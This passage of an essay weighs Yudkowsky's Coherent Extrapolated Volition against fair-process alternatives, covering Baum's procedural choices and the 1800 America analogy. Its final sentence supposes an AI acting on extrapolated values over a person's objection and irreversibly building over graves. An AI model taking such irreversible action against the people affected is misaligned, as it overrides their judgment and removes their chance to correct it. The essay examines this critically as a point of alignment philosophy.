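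This has a practical advantage over CEV because people can judge whether a process they took part in was fair, but they can't check a prediction about their wiser selves. Somebody must still make Baum's three decisions: who deliberates, what counts as their considered view, and how the process ends if they don't agree. A person who thinks God has already settled the matter may also consider the process unfair because it treats her belief as one opinion among many.

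Yudkowsky illustrates his worry about making today's mistakes permanent by imagining Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most of those who wanted to abolish slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was worth it if it led to this. He is certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. The example is a persuasive argument against making detailed rules permanent, but less so against a principle as general as giving everyone a hearing, which would have helped the people whom Americans in 1800 ignored.

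He also expects CEV to do less than its critics fear. He guesses that people would want it to give humanity emergency first aid and time to grow up, without deciding the future for them. As people became wiser, their direct votes would increasingly determine what it did. If CEV acted only where many reasonable starting rules agreed, as they would about the rubbish tip, the choice of starting rule would matter less.

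According to Yudkowsky, CEV would have no moral authority either, and someone who disagreed with it would not be obliged to change her mind. Amina could still believe that the AI was wrong, but by then it might already have built over the graves.
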